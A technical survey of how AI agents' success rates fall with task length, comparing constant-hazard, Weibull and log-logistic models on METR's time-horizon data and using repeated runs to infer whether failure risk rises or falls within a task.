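The size of a step is arbitrary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent, which renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. If an agent has a 50% chance of doing such a task properly, its per-step reliability is 99.3% if every action is a step, and 71% if only the two outside changes are. Neither figure means much without a definition of a step, and an agent with "99% reliability" on one benchmark may be worse than an agent with 90% on another. Counting the actions an agent takes can also make a worse agent appear to be doing a longer task, because repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Measuring length by how long a human takes, as METR and Ord do, avoids both problems but assumes that each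 minute is about equally risky.

The doubling rule holds for steps of any size, as long as errors are rare. In the example, halving the error rate per action doubles the length of task the agent can finish. The error rate per outside change is much higher, at 29%, and halving it raises the length from 2 changes to 4.4, which is more than double.

Averaging reliability over easy and hard steps can also mislead. If an agent always gets 99 steps of a 100-step task right and always gets the remaining one wrong, its average reliability is 99%. The formula then predicts success in 37% of runs, but every run fails. The correct average is the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n steps' reliabilities, and a single impossible step makes it zero. When all the steps are fairly reliable, the ordinary average is close enough.

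Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which one step is much harder than the rest. Several paths lead out from the center of a network, and a model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. The first move requires looking ahead to see where each path ends, which the models they tested did not learn to do with the standard training method. Each later move only requires looking up the next link. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the first of ten moves correctly and makes no other mistakes. Its average reliability per move is 92%, so the constant-hazard formula gives it a 43% chance of success (0.92^10), when the true chance is 20%. With a hundred moves, the true chance would still be 20%, because the model makes no mistakes after the first move.

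A fixed floor under the error rate would limit the horizon however good agents became. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps, including 0.1% where no improvement could prevent the error. Halving the avoidable errors raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 126, and three more halvings raise it to 213, 326 and 443. The first halving multiplies the horizon by 1.8 and the fourth by only 1.4, and the horizon can never exceed 693 steps. LeCun's argument does not establish such a floor, because an error rate can keep falling toward zero without ever reaching it.

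Majumdar argues that some tasks have a permanent limit because the request leaves out information that determines the right answer. Formal proofs and programs with complete specifications have no such limit. If a program's specification is vague, the limit lasts only until the agent finds or asks for the missing details. For creative writing and open-ended advice, the limit is permanent because readers differ over what a good answer is. Majumdar measures the limit as a share of the uncertainty about the output, so it does not convert directly into a per-step error rate. It would cap the horizon only if new ambiguities kept arising during the work. If an agent misread only a few requests, and only at the start, its success rate would have a ceiling, but its 50% horizon could still grow indefinitely.

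## Success curves across many tasks

If the constant-hazard model is right, a single half-life should reproduce an agent's success rates across METR's tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to more than a day.

### Ord's exponentials and the ratio test

Ord's original evidence was weak because he judged the fit of his exponential curves by eye. METR plots task length on a logarithmic axis, where an exponential has an S shape much like METR's own curve, so it passes close to many of the points even if the hazard is not constant. A high R² from a curve fitted to a few averages is not much stronger evidence. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) fitted exponentials to AI systems' success rates on mathematics problems and got a median R² of 0.92 (1 is a perfect fit), but each fit used at most six points.

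The points are also noisy. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. An exponential curve with the model's 59-minute half-life gives 35% at 90 minutes and 12% at three hours. Neither this curve nor METR's log-logistic curve drops as suddenly as the data.

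The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is a sharper test. The constant-hazard model predicts a ratio of 0.32, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.25. For a single agent, that gap may have been noise, as Ord thought. But Kwa and colleagues, whose March 2025 paper he was using, had found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons across all their models, a ratio of about 0.2.

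A mistake in METR's method accounts for part of this shortfall. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made the 80% horizons of all models too short. Alexander Barry describes the mistake in METR's research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

The shortfall persists with almost no penalty on steepness. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted log-logistic curves to METR's public data in this way. The slopes imply ratios of 0.21 to 0.29 for five leading agents on the original 170 tasks, and 0.10 to 0.25 for ten leading agents on the enlarged suite. All fifteen ratios are below 0.32, but they are not independent, because the two suites share 155 tasks and several agents appear in both.

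### Hamilton's Weibull curves

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton made the formal comparison that Ord had asked for. Hamilton used the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale of the curve and κ sets its shape. In terms of the 50% horizon h, the curve is S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), which is Ord's exponential when κ is 1. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ − 1). When κ is 0.6, the rate falls by 24% every time t doubles.

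Hamilton fitted this curve and METR's log-logistic curve to each model's results, and to those of the people METR had paid to attempt the tasks. Hamilton compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the penalty is the same for each and the comparison depends only on fit. Hamilton also refitted the curves to resampled data to see how precisely the results determined κ.

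Every model had a κ below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans, while Ord describes the agents' values as clustering around 0.6. The ratio test gives similar values for the agents. On a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/κ) times the 50% horizon, so the four- to six-fold gaps that Kwa and colleagues found correspond to a κ of 0.63 to 0.82.

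Hamilton found no clear link between κ and model size. More capable models had a longer time scale s, but their curves were about as steep as their predecessors'. This agrees with METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons have matching doubling times.

The Weibull and the log-logistic fitted about equally well. Each fitted better than the other for seven language models, and a combined analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. The table shows why it is easier to reject the exponential than to choose between the other two.

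| Task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| 1/10 | 93.3% | 84.0% | 87.9% |
| 1/4 | 84.1% | 74.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 70.7% | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20.3% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 14.3% |

Between a quarter of the 50% horizon and four times that length, the Weibull and log-logistic curves stay within three percentage points of each other, while the exponential differs from them by up to 17 points. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If an agent's true success rate on those tasks is 20%, the standard error of its measured rate is about seven points, which is small enough to detect a 14-point gap but not a three-point one.

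Hamilton warned that the estimates of s and κ depend on each other and rest on limited data, especially for weak models that fail almost every task. The intervals around κ are probably also too narrow, because Hamilton resampled individual runs and, as a check, individual tasks. An agent that fails one task is likely to fail similar ones, so METR resamples whole families of similar tasks.

### Ord's change of mind

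Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A closer fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and so can never fit worse. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than it seems because they all attempted much the same tasks. Errors in the human times, or an unusual choice of tasks, could lower every κ at once.

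Ord concluded that agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than his original model implies. With a κ of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of two hours, an agent succeeds on 84% of twelve-minute tasks instead of 93%, and on 20% of eight-hour tasks instead of 6%. He also concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on but, as Zhao objects, a curve across different tasks cannot show how the hazard changes within a single task.

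Hamilton's estimate of κ for Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. The model had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so he expected its κ to be close to the human value, but the estimate was similar to those for other agents. The wide gap between the two horizons may have come from METR's older data. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR's first curve for the model had a slope of −0.40 per doubling of task length, which makes the 50% horizon about 11 times the 80% horizon. In Zhao's fit to the enlarged suite, the ratio is only 5.6, which is not unusual for a leading agent.

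### Human and AI curves

People depart much further from a constant hazard than agents do, and further than Ord wrote in 2025. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. By Ord's own rule, a constant hazard would halve their success rate with every additional 1.5 hours, to 6.25% at six hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but he gave the figures as 12.5% and 6.25%. He noted that the human success rate at 12 hours was still above 20%, which is more than 50 times the correct prediction and about three times his. A Weibull curve with the same midpoint and Hamilton's κ of 0.37 gives 22% at 12 hours.

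Human success declines more slowly than GPT-5's as tasks get longer, but GPT-5 outperformed the human testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. At that length both succeeded a little over a third of the time, and people did better on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR's log-logistic curve for humans crosses 50% at 98 minutes and reaches 22% at 16 hours. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

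Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the human curve might combine people of different ability. Suppose half of the testers had a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half had a half-life of 7.8 hours. As a group they would succeed 50% of the time at 1.5 hours and 17% of the time at 12 hours, even though each person's hazard was constant. Agents' curves do not have this problem, because METR fits a separate curve to each agent.

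The human testers' working conditions make the comparison more uncertain. METR has said that the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that they had an eight-hour limit that the agents did not have. Both conditions would lower human success on the longest tasks, so people with better incentives and more time might have an even flatter curve.

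Failures on short tasks have the opposite effect, flattening the curve and lowering κ. METR's human curve implies that professionals fail 22% of ten-minute tasks, which seems a lot for people with about five years' experience. METR left failed attempts out of its human times because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If such failures were common on short tasks, they would lower κ for reasons unrelated to how people cope with long work. The gap between 0.37 and the agents' values is therefore poor evidence that people and agents recover from errors differently.

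### Testing the curves on unseen tasks

Hamilton compared how well the curves matched the same data used to fit them. In METR's research note, Barry instead tested predictions. For each agent and each family of similar tasks, Barry left out that family, fitted a curve to the agent's other results and predicted its success on the omitted tasks. Barry compared about a dozen methods, including the Weibull, curves with thicker tails and several methods that assume no particular formula.

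A log-logistic curve with one slope for all agents had the lowest prediction error on both measures. The Weibull, a local smoothing method and most of the other log-logistic versions did worse, by similar amounts. Giving each agent its own slope apparently added more noise than information.

This partly supports Ord's argument from simplicity. If all agents share a slope, a single number describes each agent, as a half-life does in Ord's model. But the shared shape need not be exponential, and Barry did not test an exponential curve, so the test does not show how much worse it would have done.

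A more flexible curve can do better, depending on how the test is set up. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) used a step-shaped curve that assumes only that success never rises with task length. Across 18 models, its average squared error on held-out data was 0.1115, compared with 0.1212 for METR's log-logistic. Barry tried the same method but did not list it among the better methods.

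### Failures on very easy tasks

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and Barry found that these failures strongly affect the fitted curve. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by ln(2), or about 0.7, if the curve gave it a 50% chance, but by ln(1,000), or about 6.9, if the curve gave it a 0.1% chance. A few surprising failures on short tasks therefore make the whole curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

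To measure the effect, Barry changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.10 to at least 0.22, equivalent to raising a Weibull κ from about 0.5 to 0.75. For this model, much of the departure from a constant hazard comes from failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes.

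Such failures may have causes unrelated to task length, such as a misread instruction or a faulty scoring program. Suppose 5% of runs fail at the start of a task of any length, and the hazard is constant after that. The 80% horizon is then 0.27 times the 50% horizon instead of 0.32, and a Weibull curve with the same ratio has a κ of 0.86. Someone who saw only that κ might think the hazard fell steadily during the task, when it had fallen once, after the initial risk, and then stayed constant.

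### Noise in the human times

Errors in METR's human completion times also flatten the curves. Some tasks recorded as two hours long really take 30 minutes, and others take six hours. These errors raise an agent's success rate on tasks recorded as long, because some are actually shorter, and lower it on tasks recorded as short, because some are actually longer.

Barry estimated the errors from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks with both a timing and an expert's estimate. About 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. If every task length were as noisy as the expert estimates, an agent with a constant hazard would appear to have a ratio of 0.24, almost exactly what Ord found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most task lengths are less noisy because they come from timings, often averaged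 over several people.

Barry corrected for the noise by adding more of it, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. With the Weibull curve, the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. The ratio of the corrected 80% horizon to the corrected 50% horizon is 0.18, which corresponds to a κ of 0.66, compared with about 0.5 for the uncorrected horizons.

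Barry also applied the noise correction to a log-logistic curve that allows a 0.5% chance of failure on even the easiest task. This gave horizons of 7 hours 4 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. So noise and occasional blunders explain some of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the constant-hazard model, but probably not all of it. But the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, Claude's 50% horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled.

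Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters even more. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes the model's strong results on the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Even without such training, a handful of tasks can change a leading agent's horizon by hours.

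### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves all assume that tasks grow harder for agents in some regular way as human time increases. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in the analysis that revealed the flat stretch. Their first model replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can only rise, and uses the same curve for every AI. The second also gives each task its own difficulty, so tasks of equal length need not be equally hard.

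They used Barry's best method, the log-logistic with a common slope, as the baseline. They divided the families of tasks into five groups, predicted the results for each group from the other four and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures. Barry had tried flexible curves with less success, probably because each AI had its own curve. A single AI attempts too few tasks to show where the curve bends.

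The hazard rate in their models is close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises again. Neither the exponential nor the Weibull can reproduce this pattern, because a Weibull hazard that falls can never rise again.

The flat stretch matters most for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. A two-parameter curve for such a system has to cut through the stretch and comes out too shallow there. Some of the low values of κ for older models may therefore reflect an irregularity in how human time relates to difficulty rather than a steadily falling hazard. This explanation does not work for the strongest agents, whose curves hardly change across the three methods.

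Nguyen and Fithian caution that the success curve could have further flat or steep stretches for tasks longer than those in METR's suite. A curve that fits well up to 30 hours may therefore be poor at predicting success on tasks that take weeks.

### Why 99% horizons remain unknown

The choice of curve has its greatest effect on tasks that an agent almost always completes. For a Weibull curve, setting 2^(−(t/h)^κ) equal to 0.99 gives

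t/h = (ln(0.99)/ln(0.5))^(1/κ) = 0.0145^(1/κ)

With a κ of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard. For a log-logistic curve, the ratio is 99^(−1/β). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which corresponds to a β of 0.87 and a ratio of about 1/200.

The next table shows these and two other shapes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The last row uses the slope from Zhao's fit to Claude Opus 4.6.

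| Curve | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 1/110 | 6.5 minutes |
| Log-logistic, average slope | 1/200 | 3.6 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1/1,160 | 37 seconds |
| Log-logistic, Claude Opus 4.6's slope | 1/1,950 | 22 seconds |

Published estimates of the gap between the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ. Ord writes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Hamilton gives gaps of 10 and 100 times and labels both as 99.9%, but presumably meant 99% for the first. With typical values for agents, a κ of 0.6 and a slope of 0.6, the gap is smaller, at about 6 times at 99% and 19 times at 99.9%. Ord's factor of 20 is close to the gap between the two human curves, which is about 21 times at 99%.

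With a κ of 0.8, which is also within Hamilton's range, the gap at 99% disappears, so uncertainty about the steepness of an agent's curve matters as much as the choice between the two formulas. For example, in Zhao's log-logistic fits, GPT-5's 99% horizon is 1/63 of its 50% horizon on METR's original suite and 1/325 on the enlarged one.

Even the 80% horizon is less certain than METR's figures suggest. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows that the estimate can change by about a factor of ten when the statistical model allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty.

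These differences affect forecasts. With a κ of 0.6, the 99% horizon is 10.2 doublings behind the 50% horizon, compared with 6.1 under a constant hazard. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach a given 99% horizon 37 months after reaching the same 50% horizon, rather than 22 months. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and does not think the present data can settle the matter.

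Measuring a 99% horizon directly would avoid the choice of curve, but METR estimates that it would take roughly 300 diverse tasks in each band of length. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would complete all of 300 independent tasks only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049), so a perfect score would be fairly strong evidence that the agent's rate was at least 99%. A perfect score on 30 tasks would be much weaker evidence, because an agent with a 95% success rate would achieve it 21% of the time. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing the Weibull from the log-logistic at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

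## Differences between tasks and the evidence of repeated runs

METR's success curves flatten as tasks get longer, and Ord took this to mean that an agent's hazard probably falls as it works through a task. But each point on these curves is an average over many tasks, and averaging can flatten a curve even if the hazard doesn't fall during any single task.

### How constant hazards average to a falling one

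Suppose an agent has a constant hazard within each task. Half the tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The mix is the same at every task length.

| Task length (human time) | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 98.9% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 1.6% | 93.3% | 47% |
| 2 hours | 0.02% | 87.1% | 44% |
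| 4 hours | about 0% | 75.8% | 38% |
| 10 hours | about 0% | 50% | 25% |

The average success rate barely falls between one hour and two. If a single constant hazard had produced the 47%, doubling the length would have squared it, giving 22%. The agent fails almost all the hard tasks of an hour or more, so its successes at those lengths come almost entirely from easy tasks, where the risk of failure is 7% in every hour. Someone who saw only the last column would calculate a 53% risk of failure in the first hour and an 8% risk in the second, and might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

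Ord had allowed for this effect in a footnote to his 2025 essay. Zhao credits the idea to demography, citing 1979 work by Vaupel, Manton and Stallard on differences in frailty between people. Frail people tend to die earlier, so those who reach 90 are unusually robust, and a population's death rate climbs more slowly with age than any one person's risk does.

The same effect can produce METR's log-logistic curve exactly. Suppose hazard rates vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that low rates are common and very high ones rare. The average success rate at length t is then

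∫₀^∞ h e^(−λh) × e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

This is the log-logistic curve with a steepness β of 1 and a 50% horizon of h. Flatter curves, with β below 1, are also averages of constant hazards, but with a wider spread of rates.

### How much tasks of equal length differ

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much the difficulty for agents varies among tasks that take people the same time. In a February 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Moss modelled each task's difficulty as the average for its human time plus a random deviation, and used the AI systems' performance to estimate the deviations. A task one standard deviation harder than the average for its human time is as difficult for agents as an average task about 4.7 times as long. A ten-minute task could be as hard for agents as an average 47-minute task, or as easy as an average two-minute one. At two standard deviations,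 the factor is about 23.

Differences of this size are enough to explain why 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. For example, an agent could have a constant hazard on every task and a half-life of two hours on average tasks. If a third of the tasks are average, a third behave as if they were 4.7 times as long, and a third as if they were 4.7 times shorter, the agent's average success rate falls to 80% at 22 minutes and to 50% at 102 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.22, instead of the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts, and is within the range of Zhao's fits for leading agents.

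The example also shows that "the 80% horizon" can mean two things. This agent has an 80% chance of finishing a 39-minute task of average difficulty, but if the task is picked at random, it must be as short as 22 minutes for the agent to have the same chance. Moss calls these lengths the *typical* and the *marginal* horizon. They differ because an unusually easy task can raise an 80% chance by at most 20 percentage points, while an unusually hard one can lower it by up to 80. In Moss's model the two horizons agree at 50%, where the effects of easy and hard tasks balance.

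At an 80% success rate, Moss found that the typical horizon was longer than the marginal one by a factor of about ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one 48 seconds, while METR had reported 15 minutes. A manager who gives an agent an unfamiliar task needs the marginal figure, because nobody knows in advance whether the task is unusually hard for that agent.

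Moss first described METR's figure as roughly the typical horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that it was closer to the marginal one, because METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks, so hard tasks already pull the curve down. Moss accepted that "typical" was wrong but doubted that "marginal" was right. A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the one to estimate, but a similar model the statistician had built gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's spread was too large because it included tasks whose human times were only estimates. The statistician recalled that, for some of the tasks, only about 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss agreed that this could explain the disagreement.

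The factor of 4.7 therefore combines real differences in difficulty with errors in METR's human times. Both persist when an agent repeats a task, because the task and its human time do not change between runs.

Repeated runs show directly that agents find some tasks much easier than others of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if an agent's chance of success depended only on task length, all of its runs on a task should have had the same result for about 60% of the sets of runs in METR's data. The actual figure was 83%. The expected figure is as high as 60% because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given agent. Six runs that each have a 95% chance of success will all have the same result about 74% of the time, compared with only 3% if the chance is 50%.

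### Measures of repeated success

Benchmarks use two measures of repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. (Here k is the number of runs, not the within-task shape k.) An agent that succeeds in half its runs on every task has a pass@2 of 75% and a pass^2 of 25%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the standard estimates. If c of n runs succeeded, pass^2 is the share of all pairs of runs in which both succeeded, or c(c − 1)/(n(n − 1)). For six successes in eight runs, that is 15 of 28 pairs, or 54%. Squaring the success rate gives 56%, which is slightly too high because it also pairs each run with itself. The estimates require that earlier runs not change anything that affects later ones, such as a customer record.

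Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools while talking with a simulated user. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts but succeeded eight times out of eight only 25% of the time. These results show that the agent was unreliable, but also that its chance of success varied between tasks. If its chance had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight only 1.9% of the time (0.61^8). If it had always succeeded on 61% of the tasks and always failed the others, the figure would have been 61%.

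Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose using the gap between pass^k and the k-th power of the single-run rate as a warning sign. A large positive gap, such as the 23 points in this example, means the runs share something that affects their results, but the gap does not identify what it is. Tasks may differ in difficulty, or the runs may have had the same faulty prompt or stored data.

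The full distribution of success rates across tasks gives a more complete description. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) assumes that each task has its own chance of success for a given agent and scoring program, and estimates the distribution of those chances from repeated attempts. With few attempts per task, the observed success rates vary more than the underlying chances do, since two tasks that each have a 50% chance of success can produce one success in six attempts and five in six. More attempts per task reduce this error but cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

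Agents are far from consistent between runs. Princeton's *Key Findings*, from a project that tracks agent reliability, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but take them in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely between runs.

### Inferring the hazard from repeated runs

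Pass^2 can also help to determine whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. Zhao showed how in November 2026, starting from a model in which every task has a success curve of the same shape but its own time scale:

S_i(t) = 2^(−(t/h_i)^k)

Here h_i is the length at which the agent would have a 50% chance of completing task i, and k is the within-task shape parameter. As with Hamilton's κ, k = 1 means the hazard is constant, k < 1 means it falls, and k > 1 means it rises. METR's success curve is the average of these curves over all tasks.

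Zhao first asked which values of k could produce a given average curve. Averaging curves with different time scales can make the result flatter than its components but never steeper. A log-logistic curve with steepness β can therefore come from any k of at least β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ from any k of at least κ. Hamilton's κ of about 0.6 rules out values of k below that, which would mean faster-falling hazards, but it is compatible with a slowly falling, constant or rising hazard. More data of the same kind would not narrow the range, because the different values of k produce exactly the same average curve. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit to the results gave a κ of 0.53.

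Repeated runs add information because both runs face the same task. If the agent's chance of success is S_i(t), two independent runs both succeed with probability S_i(t)². Squaring doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k):

S_i(t)² = 2^(−2(t/h_i)^k) = S_i(2^(1/k) × t)

Since this holds for every task, it also holds for the average. The chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. On a log2 axis of task length, where each unit is a doubling, the two-run curve is the single-run curve moved left by 1/k.

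In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds in both runs on 87.1% of the easy one-hour tasks (0.933²) and 0.02% of the hard ones. The average is 44%, the same as the single-run rate at two hours. The two lengths are one doubling apart, so 1/k is 1 and the hazard is constant, which the flattening of the average success rate had hidden. The two-run rate at one hour would have matched the single-run rate at 1 hour 25 minutes if k had been 2, and at four hours if k had been 0.5.

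The next table shows how two-run success would vary with the within-task shape for a single log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Within-task shape k | Chance that two runs of a two-hour task both succeed | Length at which a single run has the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 33% | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 36% | 4 hours |
| 2 (rising hazard) | 43% | 2 hours 50 minutes |
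| infinite (each task always or never solved) | 50% | 2 hours |

Part of the result holds without assuming a Weibull hazard. Two runs always carry twice the risk of one. If the hazard never rises during a task, doubling the task's length at most doubles the risk, so a single run must be at least twice as long to match the risk of two runs. A shift of less than one doubling is therefore evidence that the hazard rises somewhere during the task.

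### What METR's runs show

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public sets of runs. The older set, Time Horizon 1.0, contains about 41,600 runs and covers models from 2019 to November 2025. The newer one, Time Horizon 1.1, contains about 24,000 runs and uses the enlarged suite. For each agent, Zhao fitted a log-logistic curve to the single-run results, then found how far the curve had to shift to match the two-run results.

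No agent showed a falling hazard. Zhao repeated the analysis with different subsets of tasks and different weightings, which gave more than 600 combinations of agent and method. The 95% interval for 1/k did not lie entirely above 1 in any of them. This does not amount to evidence against a falling hazard, because many of the intervals include values on both sides of 1.

For five leading agents in the older release, k appears to be above 1. The table gives estimates from pairs of runs that METR started at different times. Such runs are less likely to share an accidental fault than runs started together.

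| Agent | 1/k, older release (95% interval) | 1/k, newer release (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | |
| Claude 4 Opus | | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
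| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

A value of 0.30 means that GPT-5 succeeds in both of two attempts at a one-hour task about as often as it succeeds in a single attempt at a 74-minute task. Under a constant hazard, the single task would be two hours long instead of 74 minutes.

In the newer release, the result depends on where the human times came from. With all tasks and all pairs of runs included, nine of the ten leading agents have intervals for 1/k entirely below 1. None of the ten do when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed completing, and neither do any of the six agents with enough data on the tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also changed. The median 1/k across all the agents Zhao could analyse was 0.66 with every task included, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones.

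Mixing the two kinds of task may be part of the reason. The method can give wrong results if the two kinds have different success curves and their shares change with task length. The statistician who replied to Moss recalled that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times, so the shares do seem to change. Zhao names this and errors in the human times as possible causes but could not establish either. The older release is less sensitive, with three of its five leading agents still below 1 on timed tasks alone.

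Another analysis of the same runs gives a similar average. According to Zhao, the October 2026 preprint *The Reliability Gap*, by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, compared the usual 50% horizon with the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. Averaged over models, the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of 2.33 in the older release and 2.39 in the newer one. An agent with a usual horizon of two hours would have a four-run horizon of about 50 minutes.

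Merlet Echavarría presented this as a gap between what agents can do and what they can do dependably, and did not draw conclusions about the hazard. In Zhao's model, requiring all four runs to succeed should shorten the horizon by a factor of 4^(1/k), which is 4 under a constant hazard. A factor of 2.33 corresponds to a k of about 1.6. So agents repeat their successes more consistently than they would if every task had a constant hazard and METR's average curve came from differences between tasks. The reliability gap can still be large, since a 50-minute horizon is much shorter than a two-hour one.

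### What the inference assumes

The most important assumption is that a longer task behaves like a shorter one continued. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and any reading of METR's curves as survival curves depends on it. It cannot be tested with METR's data, because each task in the suite has only one length.

The estimate of k itself also depends on several conditions:

- Runs of the same task have to be independent once its difficulty is taken into account. A server fault that ruins a whole batch makes runs agree and k look too high. Comparing runs from different batches removes that problem, but not one that affects every batch, such as a permanently faulty scoring program.
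- The spread of difficulty has to be the same at every length. If long tasks vary more than short ones, or are more often impossible for the agent, the two curves need not differ by a simple shift.
- METR's decisions to rerun tasks must not favour hard tasks at some lengths and easy ones at others. In a constructed case where the true 1/k was 1, Zhao found that selection of this kind could produce estimates of 1.14 or 1.73.
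- The average success curve has to be log-logistic, even in the version of the argument that drops the Weibull shape. Zhao also tried a curve that assumes only that success never rises with length, but its intervals were too wide to be informative.

The last condition affects some of the evidence for a rising hazard in o3 and GPT-5. Their fitted curves in the older release have a β slightly above 1, and no average of constant hazards can produce a true log-logistic curve that steep. On such a curve, the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. But the ratio is also above a quarter, at 0.32, on an exponential curve, which has a constant hazard. A steep fit is therefore evidence of a rising hazard only if the log-logistic formula is right.

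Random errors in the human times probably have the opposite effect. If the recorded times scatter around the true ones, the errors make the curves look farther apart and k look too low. When Zhao corrected for this, the median 1/k for leading agents fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older one. The correction would be mistaken if the true times instead scattered around the recorded ones, as they might if an expert recorded many tasks of different lengths as "about two hours".

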